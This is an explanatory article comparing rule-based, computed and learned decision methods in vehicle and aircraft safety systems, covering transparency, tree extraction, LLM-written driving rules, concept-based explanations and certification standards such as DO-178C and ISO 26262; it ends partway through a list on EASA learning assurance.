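# Rule-based and learned decision methods in safety-critical vehicle systems: transparency, verification and hybrid designs

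## Two ways for a vehicle to decide, and the argument about them

Cars, aircraft and trains carry software that makes or recommends decisions on which lives depend, such as when to brake for a pedestrian or whether to climb away from another aircraft. Engineers call these systems safety-critical and design their decision methods in two main ways. In a rule-based method, engineers write the conditions and actions explicitly. In a learned method, a training algorithm fits the behaviour to data or rewards, usually by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network.

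Both approaches are decades old. In 1989 ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a vehicle using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser scan, but industry relied mainly on hand-tuned rules for more than two decades afterward. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) place the shift to learned methods in 2024 and 2025, when networks trained on recordings from large vehicle fleets began to overtake the hand-tuned systems.

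### From sensing to control

A conventional self-driving car processes information in a sequence of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) collect measurements, and a localisation step places the car on a map. Perception software detects and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts where those objects will be over the next several seconds. The planner uses those forecasts to choose the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

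*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain that ends with a person. The equipment interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks each one, computes whether it poses a collision threat and advises the pilot what to do, such as descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

The planner in the car and the advisory logic in the aircraft each implement a policy. Katz and colleagues give the standard definition, in which a policy maps states to actions and a state is the information the system has about its situation. Either a set of if-then statements or a neural network can be a policy.

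A vehicle in traffic operates in a closed loop because each action changes the situation it meets next. Tests often leave this out. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded drive, and researchers measure how far its proposed path lies from the human driver's. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the robotaxi company, likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but never responds. A closed-loop test needs a simulator or a real road. The simulator in *NeuroNCAP* (2024), a benchmark of near-crash situations, repeats four steps: it renders the camera images for the car's present position, obtains a path from the planner, converts the path into steering and acceleration, and moves the simulated car.

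The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two planners. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) show this with one drive in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. A rule-based planner picks a different lane from the human's and scores badly in open loop, but it stays on the road throughout in closed loop. A learned planner picks the human's lane and scores well in open loop, but in closed loop its small errors accumulate and it drifts off the road.

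### A written rule

*NeuroNCAP* includes a simple rule under which the car keeps its speed until an object appears in a corridor ahead of it, and then brakes. The corridor extends 2 metres to either side and as far ahead as the car travels in two seconds, which is 20 metres at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The car therefore brakes when the time to collision is under two seconds.

That explanation is exact only for a stationary object, because the rule has no term for the object's own speed. If the vehicle and a car 15 metres ahead are both travelling at 10 metres per second, the rule calls for braking although the gap is not closing. If a car approaches head-on at that speed, braking starts about one second before impact. Anyone can work this out from the text of the rule without running it.

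Rules can also take the form of a formula. The Intelligent Driver Model, more than twenty years old, sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the car in front:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}$$

An engineer picks the acceleration limit $a$, the target speed $v_0$, the exponent $\delta$ and the safety margin $s^*$. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, and the car accelerates until it nears $v_0$. When the gap shrinks to $s^*$, the last term equals $a$ and cancels the first. At half of $s^*$ it equals $4a$, and the car brakes at a rate of at least $3a$.

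Dauner and colleagues built a complete planner, PDM-Closed, on this formula. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions relative to the centre of the lane. It simulates four seconds of driving along each path and scores the result for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. It follows the highest-scoring path unless that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, in which case it brakes hard.

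### Training a network

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of human driving. The network receives what the driver saw and outputs an action. The training algorithm compares that action with the driver's, adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference, and repeats this over all the recordings. NVIDIA trained its steering network PilotNet this way, using images from a single front camera paired with the driver's steering angle. Iberraken and Adouane (2023) report in *Safety of autonomous vehicles* that the motive was to eliminate hand-coded rules.

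The weakness is that competent drivers seldom stray towards the edge of the road, so the recordings hold few examples of how to get back. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), once the network deviates from the human's line, it enters situations that are rare in its training data, and its errors compound until the car leaves the route or hits something. This difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use is called distribution shift. Developers have countered it by adding artificially disturbed drives to the data, so that the network also trains on recoveries.

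Reinforcement learning needs no human examples. The network acts, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward or penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the network to increase its reward over time. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a loop inside the company's simulator. People still define the reward by hand, including how heavily to penalize a collision relative to, for instance, a jerky stop.

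Developers often use imitation learning first and reinforcement learning second. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how imitation produces natural driving in common situations, and reinforcement learning then improves driving in rare and dangerous ones by rewarding wider safety margins and smoother driving. How much of the improvement carries over to real roads depends on the design of the reward and the fidelity of the simulator.

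### Policies that a computer works out

Some policies are neither rule-based nor learned. ACAS X, for example, uses a large table of numbers that a computer calculated in advance. It is the successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment that airliners must carry today, which uses if-then rules.

For vertical manoeuvres, the designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter using the difference in altitude, the two climb rates, the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The model gives probabilities for what happens next, allowing for random accelerations by the other aircraft and slow reactions by the pilot. The designers also set a large penalty for a collision and a small one for an alert or a reversal of earlier advice. An algorithm called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of collision, computing the expected total penalty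 for each possible piece of advice in each situation. In flight, the equipment looks up the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

The system's policy is computed from the model and the costs, rather than written as rules such as "climb if the intruder is below" or learned from recorded manoeuvres. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the resulting policy delays its alert when the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, until it becomes clear whether that aircraft will end up above or below.

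Planners in cars can do a similar calculation while driving. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes one that repeatedly searches for the controls that give the lowest total cost over the next three seconds, counting discomfort, unsuitable speed, distance from the intended path and closeness to other road users. Look classes it as rule-based because engineers wrote the costs by hand, and PDM-Closed is classed the same way. The hand-written part of a "rule-based" planner in a benchmark may therefore be mostly a list of costs.

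### Where the learning sits

In a modular design, each stage is a separate part, and engineers can train some parts and hand-code others. Stanley, the Stanford car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge desert race in 2005, had a conventional modular layout with machine learning in many of its modules.

In an end-to-end design, one training process shapes every step from sensor data to driving action. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, defends the approach by citing decisions that are hard to code by hand, such as whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

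The term has since broadened. Guan and colleagues also count systems with recognisable modules as end-to-end, provided that training couples the modules to the final driving task. One example is UniAD, a widely used research model with modules for tracking, mapping and forecasting, followed by a learned planner. Because UniAD is modular, Look could freeze its perception and replace its planner with hand-written ones.

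In a hybrid architecture, learned and rule-based parts share the decision. It often includes a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether a proposed action is acceptable, and a fallback, a simpler behaviour (often braking) that takes over when the monitor rejects the action. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end network that does the driving with a parallel "classical safety stack". The self-driving developer Aurora builds on the clear rules in traffic codes that every driver must obey, which it calls invariants.

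Waymo rejects a pure end-to-end network because people cannot easily see how such a network reaches a decision. It checks every proposed path with a separate validation layer, which enforces physical limits and traffic law but is itself AI-based. Each part of a vehicle therefore has to be classified separately as rule-based or learned.

### The argument in four premises

Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, make a compact case for combining the two kinds, as the justification for a simulated car in which written braking rules supervise a learned controller. Their case has four premises:

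1. Rule-based methods dominate safety-critical systems because people can read them.
2. Rule-based methods cope badly with several requirements at once, such as safety, comfort and efficiency.
3. Learned methods cope better with several requirements, but they are opaque.
4. A combination keeps the strengths of both.

Premise 1 rests on the idea that developers must be able to track every part of an automated decision to prevent accidents caused by design errors. For premise 2, Aksjonov and Kyrki point out that much human knowledge is implicit, so people cannot write down all that they know, and that universal hand-written rules are complicated and prone to hidden errors. Reinforcement learning avoids these problems because designers can express each requirement as a separate reward, but the resulting system is a "black box".

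The argument continues in recent work. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) describes rule-based planners as interpretable but not scalable, and learned ones as flexible but without safety guarantees. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, makes a similar case for hybrids of modular and end-to-end designs. That contrast differs from the one between rule-based and learned methods, because a modular car may use many neural networks.

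Premise 1 contains a factual claim and an explanation for it. An inventory of what vehicles carry could settle the factual claim. The explanation needs evidence from certification, the formal acceptance by an authority or assessor that a product meets set safety requirements. Assessors may depend on reading the rules or on verifiability, which is how far anyone can show, by proof or exhaustive check, that a system meets a stated requirement. Transparency also covers being able to read, trace, explain or predict a system's decisions, and a rule set could allow one of these without the others.

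Testing premise 2 and the first half of premise 3 requires closed-loop comparisons that put both kinds of planner in the same situations and score them on several requirements. The nuPlan simulator, which Dauner and colleagues used, computes such a score by averaging time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, then multiplying the average by penalties, so a collision with another vehicle usually reduces the score to zero.

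A planner's score depends partly on the test set-up. nuPlan gives the planner perfect knowledge of every object, which no real car has, whereas Look's experiment on UniAD gives both kinds of planner the same imperfect perception. A planner can also score higher if its internal scoring resembles the benchmark's, as PDM-Closed's does.

The word "robustness" complicates premise 3. Aksjonov and Kyrki write of "robustness to multiple requirements", but the term more commonly means how well a system keeps meeting its requirements when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. A planner could balance comfort against safety very well on familiar roads and still fail in fog, so showing robustness in the common sense requires tests under changed conditions. The charge of opacity requires different evidence, about whether engineers can trace a network's mistake to a cause or predict what it will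 do next.

Driving scores are relevant to only part of premise 4. *Mosaic* (2026) compares planners on a nuPlan benchmark and finds that closed-loop scores rise substantially when developers add a rule-based component to a learned planner. The combination is also supposed to keep the assurance that comes with written rules, but a higher average score cannot establish that. Establishing it requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a hybrid, the argument would have to show that the monitor catches the dangerous actions and that the fallback is safe in every situation where it takes over, including when perception has missed an object in the road.

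## What transparency means: readable, traceable, explainable, predictable

Premise 1 credits the dominance of rule-based methods to the fact that people can read them, but reading is only one of the four properties that "transparency" covers. Each has its own test:

- A policy is readable if a person can follow its logic and work out the action without a computer.
- It is traceable if each behaviour leads back to a requirement that somebody wrote down, such as a speed limit or a minimum following distance.
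- It is explainable if the system, or a tool attached to it, can supply the true reasons for one particular decision.
- It is predictable if an engineer can say beforehand what the vehicle will do in a given situation.

The two-second braking rule in *NeuroNCAP* is readable, explainable and predictable. Whether it is traceable depends on documentation outside the code, because the rule does not show why the threshold is two seconds rather than three.

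### How the properties come apart

Written rules usually stop being readable because they grow too large. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds an action. The maximum number of leaves doubles with every level. A tree of depth 5 has at most $2^5 = 32$ leaves and fits on a page, but a tree of depth 20 can have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, which is too many for anyone to read even though each path to a leaf is a plain if-then rule.

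The huge tree is still explainable because any one decision passes through at most 20 questions, and the answers give a complete and true account of why the tree produced that action. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that a computer can always recover the rules behind a deep tree's action, but a person cannot carry out the computation unaided.

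A system with readable logic can also be hard to predict. The logic of PDM-Closed can be described in a paragraph, but an engineer would have to simulate and score all 15 of its candidate paths to predict what it will do at a busy junction. The choice is easy to explain afterwards if the car has logged those scores.

People can predict some systems that they cannot read. An engineer who has watched a network-controlled vehicle stop at the same line hundreds of times will expect it to stop there again, and will usually be right. But the engineer has little basis for that expectation once the line is worn or covered in snow.

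### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand directly, rather than build opaque ones and explain them afterwards. She calls it a myth that more accurate models are always less interpretable. On structured data with meaningful columns, simple models such as short rule lists often perform about as well as neural networks.

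Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate a person's risk of being arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, while an algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three if-then rules that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the rule list had similar rates of correct and false alarms.

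CORELS looks for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible list is hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Whether a method is rule-based or learned does not determine whether people can read it. CORELS learned its rules from data, and anyone can read them. Human experts designed COMPAS, but it is opaque because the company keeps it secret. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could follow it if they were allowed to see it. Similarly, a car maker's confidential braking code may be readable to the engineers who wrote it, but others cannot see it.

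Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading the models and correcting errors they noticed in the data.

She objects that explanations produced after the fact are not fully faithful, meaning that they do not always match what the model computes. Such an explanation is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it agreed with the original everywhere, developers could replace the original with it, so it must differ somewhere. If it agrees in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which ones are wrong.

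Two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, so matching outputs do not show that the models work alike. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that this does not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely match the scores of one that does not.

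Some explanations leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. For one photograph of a dog, the map for the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A map that highlights a pedestrian would likewise show that those pixels influenced the output, but not how the network used them.

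### Whether the argument reaches driving

Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, and lists work in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, but not driving. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, which is sympathetic to the claim, makes it only for structured tables of the sort lenders use. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that inherently readable models cannot represent many real problems. It cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average outcome, even if it is opaque.

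In a modular car, Rudin's evidence is more relevant to the planner, which receives a table-like list of objects with positions and speeds, than to perception, which starts from pixels and laser returns. She concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Even for the planner, her evidence is an imperfect match because her examples are single predictions about a person or a power cable, while a planner acts repeatedly in a closed loop, where a small loss of accuracy can compound.

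Bellone, Sell and Soe (2025), in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, conclude that a fully readable driving system is probably impractical, because decision trees and rules may miss the nuance of traffic. They attribute the difficulty to the behaviour of other road users. Steering a car along a known path at a set speed is a solved problem, with controllers that engineers can analyse on paper. They propose writing rules for high-level choices such as lane changes and leaving object detection to neural networks. They argue from experience and report no experiment, so their view of the limits of rules is informed opinion.

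### Extracting a tree from a trained network

One attempt to escape the choice trains a network first and then replaces it with a tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, called their method VIPER. It works in a loop:

1. Train a neural network on the task by reinforcement learning.
2. Run the network, record each situation with the action it chose, and fit a decision tree to the recordings.
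3. Run the tree, and compute what the network would have done in the situations that the tree reached.
4. Add those examples to the data, fit a new tree, and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 deals with distribution shift, since the tree's own mistakes lead it into situations that the network never visited. VIPER also weights each situation $s$ by

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total future reward that the network would collect from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it took action $a$ first and then carried on as usual. The difference is large where a wrong action would be ruinous and near zero where any action would do. The tree therefore spends its questions on the situations that matter. On the video game Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), and an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

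For a smaller version of the game, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that scored perfectly in every test run. A solver that checks all starting positions then found one from which the tree could lose. When the ball was near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. Because the tree was readable, Bastani and colleagues could find the bad action. They added a single question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The original network did not lose from that position, so the extraction had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had faults of its own.

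Trees were also quicker to check. For five situations in the full game, the team computed how far the inputs could move before the tree's action changed. Each computation took under three seconds. On a comparable network, a leading verification tool of the time took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

VIPER avoids Rudin's complaint about faithfulness because the tree replaces the network, so its tests determine each action. But the tree can be too large to read easily. Balancing a pole on a cart took only three nodes, while controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757, and that tree still scored slightly below the network (4,014 against 4,189). City traffic is much more complicated than either task. The Pong trees also took the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input, not the screen image.

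A tree's size depends partly on the algorithm and partly on the task. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when a tree approximates the network badly, the extracted policy also performs badly.

Extracting a decision tree from a network does not improve traceability, because the tree's thresholds come from the network's behaviour and not from requirements. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) includes translating a whole network into a more readable model among its types of explanation, but lists no study that had done this for end-to-end driving.

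### Having a language model write the rules

Large language models offer another route because they can write code from a description of the task. *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three roles, all filled by OpenAI's o3-mini. The planner writes driving tactics in ordinary language, each with a name, conditions for use and a priority. The coder turns them into a Python decision tree. After a crash in simulation, the summarizer examines the recorded movements, judges whether the tactic or the code was at fault and proposes a correction. The finished tree drives without the language model.

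The tests used highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. The policy picks one of five actions once a second: keep going, speed up, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. Zeng and colleagues compared the tree with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with DiLu, which queries a language model for every decision. The table gives the average seconds of safe driving over 20 random runs. Density is the simulator's setting for how tightly cars fill the lanes.

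| Traffic | PPO | DiLu | ADRD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 10.90 | 23.00 | 25.15 |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 8.60 | 16.00 | 16.75 |
| 6 lanes, density 3.0 | 5.50 | 10.10 | 13.55 |

ADRD led in all three settings, but in the middle one it beat DiLu by only 0.75 seconds, which is weak evidence with 20 runs. The PPO network was small (two layers of 128 units) and trained for only 90,000 steps. The simulated car also cannot drive slower than 20 metres per second (72 km/h), so it cannot stop. ADRD's clearest advantage is decision speed. Its tree takes less than a millionth of a second per decision, whereas DiLu took 12 to 14 seconds, far too long for a car that must decide every second.

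The trees grew as traffic became denser. With instructions to drive aggressively, the tree had 49 nodes and a depth of 10 at a traffic density of 0.75, and 65 nodes and a depth of 34 at 1.25. A tree that deep with so few nodes must be largely one long chain of "otherwise, if" conditions. To understand the last action in the chain, a reader has to keep track of more than thirty conditions that did not apply. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. Instructions to drive conservatively gave a shallower tree. The experiments measured driving time, decision speed and tree size, but not whether people could follow the trees.

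ADRD is more traceable than VIPER because an engineer can follow a branch of the code back to a tactic in plain language and change it. But a language model wrote the tactic, so it becomes a requirement only when someone responsible for the vehicle has reviewed and adopted it.

### Driving networks that report their reasons

A third approach leaves the network in control and adds an explanation of its decisions. Some driving models, for example, produce a sentence to explain each action. Bellone and colleagues warn that such text often only describes the scene, and that language models can always generate an understandable explanation that misrepresents how the system works.

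Suppose a car brakes because of a shadow on the road while a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. The explanation "slowing for a pedestrian" would be fluent and plausible but false. To test that explanation, an engineer has to remove the pedestrian from the scene and see whether the car still brakes.

The self-driving company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to build faithfulness into the design with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), published in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net expresses the planner's internal state as named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and shows them on a display. Tomov, a Motional engineer who co-led the study, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the final decision stage acts only on these concepts, so the displayed reasons cause the behaviour. Driving performance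 changed by less than 1% in benchmarks.

The team drove the system on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with a safety operator at the wheel. In one test the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the reason. That theory fitted every stop, much as ProPublica's model fitted the COMPAS scores, until the researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The display correctly reported why the planner had stopped the car, even though the planner was wrong about the road, and an engineer needs that information to find the fault.

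In another test, the car stopped properly for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account, and the safety driver became more careful. Later analysis confirmed that a separate backup system had braked. This is the best evidence that the concepts were faithful, because the researchers checked the displayed reasons against another record of what the car had done.

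This evidence is limited to two cases from an older, experimental planner with known gaps, where revealing faults were easier to find. Concept-based models also have a general weakness that MIT News described in March 2026 as information leakage. A model may use information that none of its named concepts describes, even when every decision is routed through those concepts. For instance, a score labelled "close to cyclist" could also carry information about lane width, so the stated reason would be genuine but incomplete.

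The study also measured whether the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that safety drivers on the track made more accurate predictions with the display, and that a larger simulation study with non-experts gave similar results. Measuring prediction accuracy is more useful than asking people whether they trust the car, since a fluent false explanation could also raise trust.

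### What an assessor, an investigator and a passenger need

An assessor approving a vehicle before it goes into use needs traceability above all, because safety standards expect developers to link software to written requirements. The assessor also needs predictions that hold across every permitted condition. Good explanations of a few decisions cannot provide these predictions, but reading the policy can if it is small enough. The ACAS X table is too large for a person to read through, but a computer can check its fixed entries.

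A crash investigator needs the true reasons for one decision. The tree with a million leaves would work well here, because the investigator needs only the 20 answers that led to the action and the sensor data behind them. A language model's explanation would not be enough unless somebody had tested it by changing the inputs and rerunning the decision. The investigator also has to know which component acted. In the cyclist test, the backup system stopped the car, but someone watching a video of the stop would have credited the planner.

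A passenger mostly needs to know what the car is about to do and has no use for the code or the requirements. A safety driver also needs to know what the car is about to do, and may have only a second or two to take over. A wrong explanation can be worse than none for both. The operator who blamed the cone, for example, would have expected a clear run on the next lap if the cone had been removed.

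## Why certification favours written rules

Testing alone cannot establish that an airliner's software is safe enough. Under guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure may occur only about once in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous running. Assessors applying the established standards therefore judge software largely by how its developers made it. The standards require developers to produce documents that an assessor can follow from a hazard to the lines of code and back through the tests. Hand-written rules fit this process well, but neural networks do not, because nobody can trace their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to requirements and the usual measure of thorough testing is not meaningful for them.

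### From hazard to test

One hazard of automatic emergency braking is that the car brakes hard on a clear motorway and the driver behind runs into it. Engineers rate the hazard and set a safety goal, for instance that the car must never brake fully without an obstacle ahead. They turn the goal into requirements for the whole system and then for its software, divide the software into units, and write the code for each unit. Testers then follow these steps in reverse, checking the units against their design, the assembled software against its requirements and the vehicle against the safety goal. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025) describes this process as a V, with development on the descending side and verification on the ascending one.

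Every item in the chain includes a reference to the item above it. An assessor can therefore trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to the code and tests behind it. How much of this work is needed depends on how severe a failure would be, which each industry rates on its own scale.

Aircraft software follows DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart EUROCAE (the European edition is ED-12C). The standard sorts software into five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level C has 62 and level D has 26. From level C upwards, developers must refine the requirements until a programmer can write code from them without further information, and must trace the code to them. The level also depends on the aircraft. According to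 EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, software whose failure could be catastrophic needs level A in a large passenger aircraft but may need only level C in many small general-aviation aircraft.

Car makers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (up to 4), and for how hard it would be to avoid the harm (up to 3). The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D. Each point below 10 lowers the level by one, and at 6 or below ordinary quality management is enough. Steering that swerves by itself at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3, so it is rated ASIL D. For each level the standard recommends methods more or less strongly, so a company may use a different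 method if it can justify the choice.

European railway software long followed EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023. The scale runs from basic integrity to safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4), the usual level for an interlocking, the equipment that keeps signals from sending trains into conflicting routes. The chain from requirements to tests is much the same as for aircraft software, but the rail standards also include many rules about who does the work, such as separating the people who validate software from those who write it. They also rate individual techniques. The 2011 edition of EN 50128 rated artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards. That rating covers one narrow use and is not a ban, but a developer who goes against it must record why.

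### Four tests instead of eight

Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. The code might contain the rule "brake if the system is on (A) and either the radar (B) or the camera (C) reports an obstacle", which has the form A and (B or C).

A single test in which the car brakes can run every line of this rule. Adding a test in which it does not brake covers both outcomes. But the camera could detect nothing in both tests, which would leave its effect on braking untested.
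Testing every combination of the three inputs would reveal any effect, but would take $2^3 = 8$ tests.

Modified condition/decision coverage is a compromise. For each condition, the developers need a pair of tests between which only that condition changes and the decision changes with it. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: system on | B: radar | C: camera | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
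| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of the switch alone, tests 1 and 3 that of the radar, and tests 3 and 4 that of the camera. A decision with $n$ separate conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests, so ten conditions can take as few as 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination. DO-178C requires this modified condition/decision coverage at level A, coverage of both outcomes of each decision at level B, coverage of every statement at level C, and no such coverage at level D. ISO 26262 highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage at ASIL D.

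Full coverage does not prove the code correct. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (A and B) or C, the camera can brake the car even when the system is off, yet all four tests still pass and the coverage tool reports 100% for the faulty code. A different test 2, with the system off, the radar silent and the camera reporting an obstacle, would cover the correct code equally well and expose the mistake.

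Measuring code coverage is more useful when coverage is incomplete. If tests drawn from the requirements never reach some piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

### The same measure on a neural network

A typical unit in a neural network computes

$$y = \tanh(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $x$ are its inputs, the $w$ its weights and $b$ an offset. The function tanh is a smooth curve that squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The program that runs the network is a short set of loops that repeats this sum for every unit. It contains no "if" that depends on the scene, so one camera image runs every line, and a blank image would do as well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, confirm that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The same code filled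 with random weights would also score 100%, although it could not drive at all, because training changes the numbers and leaves the code alone.

Many networks use a different function, which replaces negative sums with zero and so contains a branch. This hardly helps, because every unit shares the same line of code, and one image that makes some sums positive and others negative covers both outcomes. Testers could treat each unit as its own decision and require tests that switch it on and off. But no requirement describes what it should mean for unit 57 to be on, so a unit that never switches does not indicate a missing test or requirement in the way that unreached code does.

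Tracing fails for a related reason. In a written braking rule, the number 2.0 may be the time to collision in seconds, and an engineer can look up the requirement behind it. A weight has no such meaning by itself. Because tanh is symmetric,

$$w_2\tanh(w_1x) = (-w_2)\tanh(-w_1x)$$

and anyone can flip the signs of both weights without changing what the network does. In a layer of 128 such units there are $2^{128}$ ways to choose the signs, all giving the same behaviour, and reordering the units gives many more. A requirement about behaviour cannot single out one weight when a network with different weights behaves identically. Changing a weight on its own, meanwhile, shifts the output a little in a great many situations at once. In their slides on the draft aviation standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee members put the difficulty in similar terms: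 the machine develops the low-level design, and that design does not trace directly to functional needs.

A more common complaint is that networks are random. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of that committee, still attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI. This is wrong for a network whose weights stay fixed after training, because the same input gives the same output apart from small differences in computer arithmetic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also reject the complaint, but they overstate their case by adding that similar inputs bring consistent responses. Slightly altering an image can change a network's answer, and they list sensitivity to small variations among the things developers have to test.

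### What vehicles carry in 2026

The claim that rule-based methods dominate safety-critical systems holds best close to the hardware. Anti-lock brakes release pressure when a wheel is about to lock. A railway interlocking follows the same kind of rule, clearing a signal only if the points are locked, the track ahead is free and no conflicting route is set. Power steering and airliner flight controls follow control laws that engineers wrote and analysed. In self-driving cars, Fernández Llorca and colleagues find that AI has a predominant role in localisation, perception and planning, and a somewhat smaller one in control.

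The claim does not hold for higher-level functions such as planning. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that end-to-end deep learning is becoming predominant in planning, and Tesla's and Waymo's networks already choose paths and speeds on public roads. Even where a written rule determines the final action, a network often supplies the information the rule depends on. Automatic emergency braking may have a threshold that anyone can read, but if the camera network misses a pedestrian and no other sensor detects the person, the system never applies that threshold.

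European law shows how hard it has become to separate a vehicle's learned parts from the rest of it. The EU's AI Act attaches obligations to AI that serves as a "safety component" of a product. In machinery law, that term covers parts the product could run without, such as an emergency stop. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that virtually every safety-relevant component in a self-driving car is also needed for driving, so the older definition does not fit.

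Cars and aircraft also differ in who must approve them before use. An aviation authority must approve equipment before an airline can fly with it. American car makers certify their own vehicles, so no assessor had to approve Tesla's network before customers used it. Elsewhere, an authority approves the vehicle first, under rules such as UN Regulation 185 on automated driving.

### What replaces code tracing

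The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked out the fullest substitute and calls it learning assurance. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, explains that it may be difficult to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, as developers do for conventional systems. The agency therefore wants evidence about the data and the training as well. In the account that Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give, the work runs roughly as follows:

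1. Engineers define what the component must do and its operating domain, meaning the conditions in which it may run. A runway detector might have a domain of daylight approaches to paved runways.
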